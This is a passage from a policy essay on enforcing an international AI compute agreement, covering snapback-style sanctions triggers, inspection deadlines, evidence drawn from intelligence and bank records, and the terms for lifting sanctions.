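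The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran shows how to write a sanctions trigger that a veto can't block. If a participant complained of a serious violation, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Because the vote was on keeping them lifted, a veto couldn't stop their return. Britain, France and Germany started the process in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later. But Russia and China called the move invalid, and a country that rejects the trigger is unlikely to enforce the sanctions.

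Thirty days would also be too long for AI. The developer with 100,000 H100s could finish six runs of 10^25 calculations in that time. A better trigger would be an act that comes before training, such as buying unregistered chips or turning inspectors away. The MIRI draft gives a country 24 hours to admit inspectors once the Council has approved a visit, and everyone could easily see a refusal.

Other violations need proof, and the best proof is often secret. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from national intelligence services. Those services may refuse to share details that would expose a source, and a rival has good reason to distrust what they do share. Bank records could help because Chinese and American officials can both check an invoice, a dated transfer and the chips' serial numbers without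 learning how the other side's spies work. To share suspicious activity reports as well, governments would first have to change their confidentiality rules.

A sanctioned country also has little reason to abandon the model it is building if it expects the sanctions to last whatever it does. The MIRI draft requires any member that takes a Protective Action to publish the conditions for ending it, and to end it once the coalition certifies that the activity that prompted it has ceased or the violator has given up its chips. Sanctions could follow the same rule, but American sanctions would need careful wording because Congress can pass laws that make it hard for a president to lift them.

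Finke warns that an easily verified condition for lifting sanctions may not address the real danger. Inspectors can count the chips a country hands over, but they can't be sure it has deleted every copy of a model it trained in breach of the agreement, since a copy fits on a few disks. It is therefore much easier to offer sanctions relief to a country caught buying chips than to one that has already finished the training run.
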